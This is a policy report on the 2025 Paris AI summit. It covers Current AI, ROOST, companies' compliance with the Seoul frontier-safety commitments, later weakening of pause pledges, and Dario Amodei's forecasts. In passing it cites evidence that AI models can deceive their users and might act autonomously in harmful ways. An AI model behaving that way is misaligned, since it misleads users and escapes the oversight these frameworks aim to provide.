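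Several signatories also stood to gain. Hugging Face benefits when more people publish open models, and small developers can't afford to gather data on the scale that Google can. They would all benefit if somebody else paid for good public datasets. The signatories were fairly open about this in their letter, which mentioned start-ups that could "thrive using these shared tools". Their shared interest made signing easy, though it doesn't make the proposal bad.

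A leader's signature on the letter did not necessarily mean that their company backed Current AI. All five of Current AI's "supporters" were organisations whose leaders had signed. Mistral was the only frontier developer whose chief executive signed, but it made no known commitment to Current AI as a company. Mensch, who had sat on the French government's AI commission with Tisné, is listed only as an individual champion. Google was the only frontier developer that promised money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all missing from the official list of backers, although Simo was on OpenAI's board.

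### What Current AI has done since the launch

Current AI spent much of its first year setting itself up. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July, five months after the launch (Current AI, 2025). It hired Ayah Bdeir, who had founded the educational-electronics company littleBits. According to her *Biography*, she led AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, before she joined.

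Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit. The Next Web reports that it gave $3.2 million to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that let Indigenous communities in the Amazon keep their data within their territory, and software for auditing AI systems.

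These grants amount to 0.8% of the $400 million. If Current AI spread that sum evenly over five years, it would spend $80 million a year, and the first grants would equal about two weeks of spending. The comparison is slightly unfair because Current AI also has to pay staff and develop products. A new funder also has good reason to start carefully, particularly with data from communities that have had little say over how it is used. Still, more than a quarter of the five-year fundraising period had passed by July 2026.

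When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir said "Scale is not always the measure" and called the opposite view a "Big Tech paradigm". This is a reasonable defence of small language projects, because a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a great deal of recording and transcription in a language that commercial developers have neglected. It is less convincing for an organisation that wants to raise $2.5 billion and offer everybody a "public option" for AI, because those are promises about scale.

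Current AI has also begun to build things itself or with partners:

- Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI worked on it with the Indian government's language unit and released the design for others to use. India was therefore a partner in a project by 2026, though it had not been one of the nine founding countries.
- Alpha Chat is an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and MIT Media Lab, put together in seven weeks. Current AI launched it in Geneva in July 2026. Each organisation supplied one part, such as the model, the safety tools or the computing power.
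- Under an agreement with Sakana AI, the two organisations plan a shared set of open components for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the large models serve badly.

The French government also chose Current AI as a partner for the third phase of "AI Pioneers", a programme supported by its France 2030 investment plan, as part of its work on AI projects for Africa.

Hugging Face and Sakana AI were only "supporters" at the launch, but both have since contributed to projects or agreed to do so. This is better evidence of commitment than their leaders' signatures, although a seven-week chatbot is more a demonstration than a lasting service. Bdeir's organisation will have to keep Alpha Chat running and up to date while competing with companies that give away capable chatbots and spend enormous sums improving them.

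Fundraising has apparently moved more slowly. Current AI put its backing at "over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web still reported a total just above $400 million a year later. Besides France, the funders it named were the Ford and MacArthur foundations, DeepMind and Salesforce, all of them original backers. Smaller donors may have joined since, but as of July 2026 there was no sign of the further $2.1 billion needed to meet the target.

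### ROOST and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that builds open-source software for child safety and content moderation. Its backers include OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games platform Roblox. Moderation software helps a website find abusive material, pass doubtful cases to human reviewers and keep a record of their decisions. Small forums and new AI companies often can't afford to build their own, as big platforms can, so open tools would save them from starting from scratch.

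The case for ROOST as a public good is quite strong. Companies don't gain much by having better child protection than a competitor, and all of them suffer when offenders move from a well-defended service to a badly defended one. So they have a reason to share child-protection tools that doesn't apply to their main products. Discord and Roblox have many young users, so they also have a direct interest in better moderation and in being seen to care about it.

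Backing ROOST commits a company to helping make shared tools, but not to using them, meeting a standard of protection or letting outsiders check the results. "Safety" also means something different here than it did at Bletchley. ROOST's tools deal with harm that people do to each other online, so OpenAI's support for them doesn't show how it tests a new model for dangerous capabilities.

The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, usually called the Coalition for Sustainable AI, was much broader. Computer Weekly reports that it had 91 partners at its launch, including 37 technology companies, 11 countries and five international organisations. France led it with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. The partners wanted to encourage work on the science, standards and technology needed to align AI with environmental goals.

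The coalition's stated aims were modest. It was to be a place for "dialogue and ambitious collaborative initiatives", identify organisations committed to the subject and keep attention on it at later AI summits and climate conferences. Companies that joined promised to take part in these activities. The aims quoted by Computer Weekly include no limit on energy or water use and no requirement to publish figures, and the partners described the initiatives as "open-ended".

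A forum like this can still be useful, because companies measure AI's energy use in different ways and need to agree on a method before anyone can hold them to a target. But the timing was awkward, as investors at the same summit were promising data centres of up to a gigawatt each. The coalition did not ask any of them to build less when it launched. Norway's digital minister, Karianne Tung, welcomed the coalition, saying she wanted to "accelerate the use of artificial intelligence" while making the technology more sustainable. Most of the companies in Paris also wanted both, so the coalition suited them.

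### Public goods or cheap goodwill?

Supporters of Current AI saw it as one of the summit's few solid results. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital said that global public institutions that create AI assets are rare, unlike ethics committees and think tanks. "It's got a mandate, it's got funding," he told Computer Weekly. Mitchell Baker, who chaired the Mozilla Foundation, thought the initiative showed how far opinion had moved since Bletchley, where "open source AI was framed as a risk". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it an important contribution to helping all countries use AI, and even AlgorithmWatch welcomed it.

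The sceptical reading begins with the money. Lomas called the $400 million "small beer" beside the French infrastructure package, and the figures bear her out:

- The French pledges were worth 280 times as much as Current AI announced.
- Even the full $2.5 billion would have come to just over 2% of those pledges.
- Two of the smaller infrastructure investors, Telehouse and Sesterce, each promised slightly more than all of Current AI's backers put together.
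- At the price Mistral later paid for its GPUs, Current AI's entire budget would buy about 6,650, less than half of Mistral's order.

Lomas also gives the best answer to this comparison, which is that Current AI was not focused on computing power. Data centres cost billions because they need expensive chips, buildings and power connections. Collecting speech in an African language or writing an auditing tool costs far less, and doing it well depends more on people than on machines. This argument fits the first grants well, but it fits rather poorly with the plan for a complete open alternative to commercial AI, from chips to applications.

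Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that many of the people it interviewed saw a tension between politicians' praise for open, inclusive and public-interest AI and their attacks on regulatory "red tape". This is a criticism of governments, but companies could also benefit from combining support for public-interest AI with opposition to regulation. A firm that opposed binding rules could cite its voluntary support for Current AI or ROOST as evidence that it was acting responsibly, though this possibility doesn't show that any particular company joined for that reason.

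Macron hoped Current AI would help in "diversifying the market", but public goods don't necessarily weaken the companies that already dominate it. Google can download an open dataset as easily as a start-up in Nairobi can, and it has far more computing power to exploit it. Smaller developers should still gain more in proportion, since Google has other sources of data and they often have none. Current AI's insistence on local control also helps, if communities can decide who uses their data. Bdeir admitted that none of the grantees had fully worked out who owns the data.

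There is little sign that Google's money has made Current AI reluctant to criticize large companies. Bdeir accuses them of building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", a description that could easily apply to Google.

The two readings fit different initiatives. Companies earned goodwill by signing the letter and joining the Coalition for Sustainable AI, but neither required much of them. ROOST and Current AI deserve more credit because they produce things that outsiders can use. Most of the credit for Current AI, though, belongs to France, the foundations and the organisations doing the work until Google and Salesforce can show otherwise. They could easily do so by publishing what they promised and how much of it they have paid.

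## Did the companies keep their earlier safety promises, and did they make new ones in Paris?

In Seoul, nine months before the Paris summit, 16 AI companies promised to each publish a safety framework by the time the summit began. Most of the large frontier developers did so, several at the last moment, but Mistral, the host country's frontier developer, did not. Frontier developers are not known to have made any new joint safety promise in Paris.

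### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four matter most. In them, the companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
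- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy)
- decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold

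In the other four paragraphs, they promised to keep improving these processes, give staff the responsibility and resources to carry them out, report publicly on progress, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that such commitments let people agree on what to do if a model becomes dangerous without agreeing on whether that will happen soon. A company that thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are decades away gives up little by promising to withhold a model that could help make one.

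The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and could withhold sensitive commercial information. The governments named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for failing. But they did ask the companies for a public document by a known date, which anybody could verify.

The date was an improvement on the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned those promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant that a company had published no adequate evidence, so some may have had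 good security without disclosing it. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so nobody could tell.

### Who met the deadline

The British government added later signatories to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

The table covers all 20 signatories and relies mainly on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The dates for later versions of Anthropic's policy come from METR's *Published company policies*. Most of the other companies' later dates come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

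| Signatory | First framework | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.0 in February 2026, then four smaller revisions |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 in April 2025 |
| Google | Before the summit, with a new version in early February 2025 | Version 3.0 in September 2025 |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | Second version, under a new name, by June 2026 |
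| Microsoft | Early February 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Early February 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
| xAI | Early February 2025, as a draft | Full version in August 2025 |
| Cohere (Canada), G42 (UAE), Magic (US), Naver (South Korea) | By early 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | After the summit, by March 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
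| IBM | None on severe risks | A summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | None on frontier models | A framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Mistral | Never | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu (China, now Z.ai) | Never | None by June 2026 |
| 01.AI and MiniMax (China), Inflection (US), Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Never | None by December 2025, and none known since |

Eleven of the 20 therefore had a framework around the time of the summit, and Nvidia followed within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged the original 16 more strictly. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This fits METR's list, on which ten of the original 16 had published something and six had not. The Midas Project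 (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise. Meta and xAI had published by then, so the group must have judged the contents as well.

Zhang and colleagues count eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to publish a framework. The eight include IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR (2025) described as "similar" to the other companies' frameworks. Accepting those documents would lower the count to six. The stricter count fits the Seoul text better, because the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung wrote about AI on devices such as phones, which most people would not expect to cause a catastrophe.

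Little is known to have changed by June 2026. A later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed no framework for the same six companies. The most recent evidence on two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It used material collected until 3 June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, and found that neither company had published a framework.

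The Chinese companies lack a framework but still face oversight. Zhang and colleagues explain that China requires providers of public-facing generative AI to register many of their models and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. But the official rules mostly cover content and ordinary security, and outsiders can't tell at what point Z.ai would consider a model too dangerous to release.

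Mistral has less of an excuse, because it is based in the country that hosted the summit and has since raised billions of euros, so it could afford to write the document. It has also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models draw up a safety framework. Mistral may therefore have a framework that it has not made public, but that wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise to publish one. The institute's reviewers gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies they graded.

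### What the February frameworks contained

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI issued frameworks in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them with the others, sometimes using versions revised later that year.

Meta covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so one that made an attack much easier might not reach it if the attackers could have carried it out with other tools.

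Microsoft used four risk levels, from low to critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is rated medium if it gives some help to an expert making a known weapon, and high if it gives real help to someone with an ordinary science education. Microsoft argued that verbal descriptions are more flexible than numerical scores while the science is young, but they also leave more room for argument when a model is close to the boundary between two levels.

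Amazon promised safeguards for models that cross its thresholds on weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. xAI published only a draft at first. It preferred numerical thresholds, which are easier to check, but in the full version of August 2025 it said it "may utilize" them.

Google and Meta added conditions that are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which both had signed without such exceptions. In its framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did something similar. Meta limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Both conditions can be defended, since one company's restraint achieves less if its competitors release equally dangerous models, and no company can spend without limit on security.

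METR checked all 12 published frameworks for their main elements. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies are on all three lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development, although the strongest promise in Seoul was "not to develop or deploy". Cohere's framework has none of the three and focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

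A safety framework can include an element without doing it well. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) reports that a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median, which implies a median of around 18%. The standard may be demanding, but the companies could score much higher by copying each other's practices.

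### OpenAI's progress report

On 7 February 2025, OpenAI published a website post and a longer progress report about its promises. The report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, shows what a company could offer in Paris without promising anything new.

The most important part concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023. OpenAI tested its models for four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. Two rules followed from the second score:

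- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below.
- It could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below.

Suppose testers find that a model would help a novice make a known pathogen, and rate its risk as high. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors its users and tests it again. If the rating falls to medium, OpenAI can release the model. If it stays high, OpenAI can keep developing the model but not release it. OpenAI must stop developing any model whose risk remains critical despite every safeguard.

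These rules were clear and close to having practical effect. METR notes that o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, had already reached the medium level for biological risk. OpenAI also judged that, without safeguards, models such as deep research, its new research tool, were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Release would soon depend on how well the safeguards worked, which OpenAI itself assessed. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee could delay a release.

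OpenAI's account of outside testing was fairly strong. Its partners included METR and another testing organisation, Apollo Research, and the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated o1-preview and o1. The company also listed bug bounties, four public reports on misuse of its models in 2024, and system cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations. It promised a system card for deep research "before we expand access", which implies that some customers already had the tool without one.

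Other entries had less to do with severe risk. They included a hackathon on clean energy, a telephone number for ChatGPT and support for ROOST, the child-safety software project. The hackathon technically counts, because the Seoul signatories had also promised to use AI on "the world's greatest challenges".

OpenAI didn't go through the eight Seoul paragraphs one by one, which would have made gaps easier to spot. It gave no risk scores for individual models, and it didn't explain how it had chosen its thresholds, although the second paragraph required this explanation. The report also seems to mix several sets of promises, probably going back to the White House promises of 2023. Its list of system cards published "since signing the voluntary commitments" includes DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's vision features, which are not among the five system cards that OpenAI counted since Seoul in its website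 post.

In a website post, OpenAI (2025) mistakenly called itself "a signatory" to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, not companies. OpenAI did sign the Seoul commitments, which it called the "Seoul Framework". The difference matters because the Bletchley Declaration set out governments' views on AI risk, while the Seoul commitments set out what companies would do.

OpenAI postponed its revision of the Preparedness Framework, which was to include new thresholds and safeguards. It promised the new version for "later this year" and wanted to take account of the discussions in Paris. The Seoul commitments didn't require a revision by February, and OpenAI already had a framework, so the delay didn't break a promise. But governments and researchers in Paris were discussing rules that OpenAI was about to replace.

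### Was there any new promise in Paris?

A new joint pledge would need at least two frontier developers behind it, and they would have to promise something about severe risks from their own models. It would also have to go beyond Seoul, for example by adding a deadline, an outside check or a common threshold. Several texts from around the summit come close in one respect or another, but none meets the test:

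- The Paris Statement placed no duties on companies, and no frontier developer signed it.
- The letter supporting Current AI, the ROOST project and the Coalition for Sustainable AI concerned public goods, online safety and the environment.
- The names that the British government added to its Seoul page on 7 February were new, but the promise was the old one.
- The frameworks of early February were separate company documents, and they were what the Seoul signatories already owed.
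- The G7's reporting framework, which also began in February 2025, is the nearest candidate. Companies that take part answer a questionnaire on risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. It was a project of the G7 rather than the summit, though, and participants report what they do without promising to do more. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

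It remains possible that some companies made private promises to governments. If so, nobody outside can hold them to it.

Two kinds of work from the earlier summits were missing in Paris, one of which was government testing of AI systems. The columnist Parmy Olson writes that Bletchley and Seoul secured specific commitments from large companies to test their systems with the new safety institutes, whereas the Paris Statement had only hazy goals such as making AI "trustworthy". She overstates the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only to consider results from outside evaluators, including governments, "as appropriate". Still, OpenAI's work with two of the institutes shows that government testing was happening in practice, and the summit could have extended it to more companies or asked for the results to be published.

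The other was a common definition of intolerable risk. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for it, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have helped a great deal, because without them each company was free to set its own. The Paris Statement contained no such thresholds. Governments had therefore also left some of their work from Seoul undone, which made it harder for them to complain about Mistral.

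Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Olson that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to run safety tests before release and share the results. Olson wanted a deadline for binding international law and clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits.

### Did nobody ask, or did nobody offer?

The companies did have frameworks to show in Paris, and earlier summits had been meant partly as a place to present and improve them. But the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that in Paris, presentations on company frameworks and new security threats took place in hotels around the city instead of at the venue, and that the participating organisations had arranged them in a hurry. He also wrote that the International AI Safety Report was given a back room. He names no companies or hotels,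 and this is one participant's account, but it fits a programme in which safety was part of a single theme.

His account supports the view that the hosts did not ask companies for new promises. Governments had brokered both main sets of earlier promises, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Companies tend to sign such promises when a government drafts a text, sets a date and invites the press. The French organisers had planned to review the existing commitments, and the Paris Statement only "noted" them, so a company that wanted to promise more had no new text to sign.

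The case against the companies is that they didn't need France's permission to make new promises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon already worked together on safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum. They could have announced a common threshold or promised outside audits without being part of the official program. Five large companies were finishing frameworks that week, so their safety staff were reasonably well prepared. OpenAI instead reported on what it had already done, and Anthropic called on governments to enforce transparency, which would have bound its competitors as well.

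The hosts' lack of interest better explains why there was no joint text, since competitors rarely agree on costly limits unless somebody brings them together. But cost more likely explains why no company is known to have made a stronger promise by itself. Zhang and colleagues cite research by the governance scholar Jonas Schuett, who argues that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A company that adds a new condition for pausing takes on the risk of an expensive pause alone, and in Paris it would have got little credit.

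### How companies rewrote their promises

OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, two months after the summit. The revised framework replaced the four-step scale with two thresholds, high and critical. OpenAI now promises not to release a model that reaches the high threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and to apply safeguards during development if a model reaches the critical threshold.

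The rule on release changed less than its wording suggests. Under both versions, OpenAI can release a capable model once it decides that the safeguards are good enough. The rule on development is softer. OpenAI previously had to stop developing models that remained at critical risk, whereas now it must have adequate safeguards. METR still counts OpenAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. The risk categories that OpenAI tracks are now biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. Persuasion is no longer one of them, even though the governments in Paris had just pledged to keep working on threats to reliable information.

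Anthropic made the most striking change in February 2026, a year after the summit, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. The argument is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the others will still build dangerous models and the careful developer will lose its influence over them. METR's policy director worried that without clear yes-or-no thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that nobody would notice when to stop.

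Anthropic's argument is serious, but the Seoul commitments were meant to address this problem. When 16 companies make the same promise, each can stop at its threshold with some confidence that the others will too. That confidence disappears if several of them never write down their thresholds and nobody enforces the promise. In that sense, the companies that ignored the deadline weakened the case for keeping the promise to stop, which was the hardest one to keep, though Anthropic is still responsible for its own decision.

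Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is debatable. The signatories agreed that their "approaches" might evolve as long as they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic gave its reasons. But that clause covers how companies meet the commitments, and refusing to develop a model whose risks they can't control is one of the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark, who chairs the institute, saying the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Tegmark is a campaigner, but the institute's grades came from seven outside experts, who still ranked Anthropic first overall, with a C+, and gave it the best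 mark for its safety framework.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million. New York will follow in January 2027. In Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole EU code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign. These obligations are firmer than anything in the Seoul text. But California lets companies write the frameworks they must follow, which gives them a reason to promise less.

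By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers all depend on several well-funded companies in the United States and China stopping at the same time, under terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. In Seoul, each had promised to stop on its own if it could not make a model safe enough.

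## Why did Anthropic call the summit a missed opportunity?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to overtake human experts within a few years and thought governments were preparing for this too slowly. He said so in a mostly polite statement that Anthropic published on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. He thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, and used the words "missed opportunity" only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that the next summit should not repeat it.

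### The forecast

Amodei wrote that AI systems would resemble a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The comparison is about numbers as well as ability, because a company with enough chips can run many copies of a very capable model at once. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted at length in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner".

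His impatience came mostly from how soon he expected such systems. India was to hold the next summit in February 2026, so if his earliest date was right, governments had one more meeting, perhaps two, before they arrived. Someone who expected them in 2050 could reasonably have seen Paris as a useful meeting about access and jobs.

### What he wanted from governments

The first of Amodei's three demands was that democracies lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries could not use it to dominate the world militarily. He wanted governments to pay much more attention to the supply chain, meaning chips, the machines that make them, and cybersecurity. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a government that controls their export can hold back a rival. He also favoured the "judicious" use of AI to defend free societies.

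This was an odd request to make of the Paris summit. China had sent a vice-premier and signed the final text, which covered only civil uses of AI. It is hard to see how France could have put staying ahead of China at the top of a joint agenda. Allied governments could have discussed that much more easily among themselves.

On security, Amodei warned that terrorists and other non-state actors could misuse AI, for example to make biological or chemical weapons, and that powerful systems might act on their own in harmful ways. He cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive their users even after training that seems harmless. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure how far models could assist with cyber attacks and weapons or act autonomously, with outside evaluators doing some of this work.

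These requests addressed a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which was that nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. The requests were also fairly modest. A transparency rule would have forced Mistral to publish a safety framework, but Mistral could still have decided how dangerous a model had to be before the company stopped.

Amodei's last demand concerned the economy. He thought AI could bring the largest change to the labour market in human history, and that week Anthropic had released its Economic Index to start tracking it. The index shows which tasks people use Anthropic's models for, and whether the AI helps a person with a task or does it for them. It covers one company's products and can't show whether anybody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Amodei therefore asked governments to use their "much greater resources" for similar monitoring, and eventually to make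 sure everyone shares in the gains.

Amodei's criticism of the summit was least fair on this point. The future of work was one of the five official themes, and the governments had just welcomed a network of observatories to study it, but he didn't mention them.

### What the statement left out

Amodei began with democratic leadership and made a separate demand about jobs. Only his demand about security dealt with safety in the sense used at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

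The statement contained no new promise by Anthropic. Amodei pointed to the company's existing safety framework and to an index that was already out.

Amodei didn't criticise any government or company by name either. He said he was pleased that more than 16 companies had made safety commitments, but didn't mention that several of them had missed the deadline for publishing a framework, or that the US and UK had refused to sign the Paris Statement. He asked the whole summit for "greater focus and urgency" and mentioned neither the EU nor its €200 billion InvestAI programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* nevertheless presented his words as a comment on Europe's plans, including InvestAI.

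He wanted governments to "accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress" and didn't ask anybody to slow AI development down.

Other, harsher critics of the summit also cited Amodei's forecast. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the organisers of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. It cited Amodei's dates alongside a warning from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, might be five years away. A RUSI article also quoted the forecast and described speakers dismissing existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

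### What he said in interviews

Schneider (2025), who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, published an interview with Amodei on 5 February, before the Paris summit. They discussed whether a race between the United States and China was inevitable, and how the US should change its controls on chip exports now that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model.

In an interview with TechCrunch, Amodei argued that safety testing had not slowed progress. If he was right, governments could require it without giving up the growth they had come to Paris to promote.

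Amodei was much blunter two weeks later on the technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (The New York Times, 2025). The blogger Manton Reece transcribed the passage about Paris. In it, Amodei advised public officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. "I don't want to look like a fool," he said, and he thought some of the people at the conference would, though he named nobody in this passage.

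### How the forecast stands at the end of 2026

The "country of geniuses" has not arrived, by Amodei's own account, but most of the period he gave for it is still to come.

Amodei held to the forecast through 2026 with only a small delay. At Davos that January, an interviewer asked whether he still stood by 2026 or 2027, and he replied that he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off" (transcript in A Letter a Day). *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in an essay published the same month, he expected powerful AI as soon as one to two years later, or between early 2027 and early 2028. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and that everyone would know if the country of geniuses existed.

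Amodei gave his most recent assessment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". But in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he said that AI "isn't yet capable" of building its own successors without human intervention and understanding. This is a good test because millions of geniuses with AI expertise should be able to do that. AI systems still fail it at the end of 2026.

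Anthropic's evidence that they are getting closer is mostly about programming. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic is well placed to observe this, but it also has a commercial interest because it sells AI models.

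Outside evidence lends some support to Amodei's prediction but doesn't settle when it will come true. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of how far the leading companies have got. That result would be work at the level of a Nobel laureate in one field, while Amodei predicted work at that level in many fields.

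Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled what would happen if, from January 2027, companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are possible only if neither milestone has been reached by January 2027, and Lifland stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. He too worries about rapid progress, so his work is an outside check on Amodei but not a sceptic's.

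The economic predictions are harder to judge. In his January essay, Amodei expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in early 2031. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a broader version from Davos, half of all white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei also predicted at Davos that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year. That looks likely to fail if he meant the whole job, because engineers still decide what to build and check the result, even at companies where AI now writes most of the code.

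The forecast has therefore done better than a sceptic in Paris would probably have expected. But it could hardly have been proved wrong before 2030, because the forecast was only that this would "possibly" happen by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly" by the end of the decade.

### From faster policy to slower AI

For more than a year after Paris, Amodei rejected the idea of slowing AI down. In July 2025 he said on a podcast that it made him angry when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down", according to Fortune (2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop.

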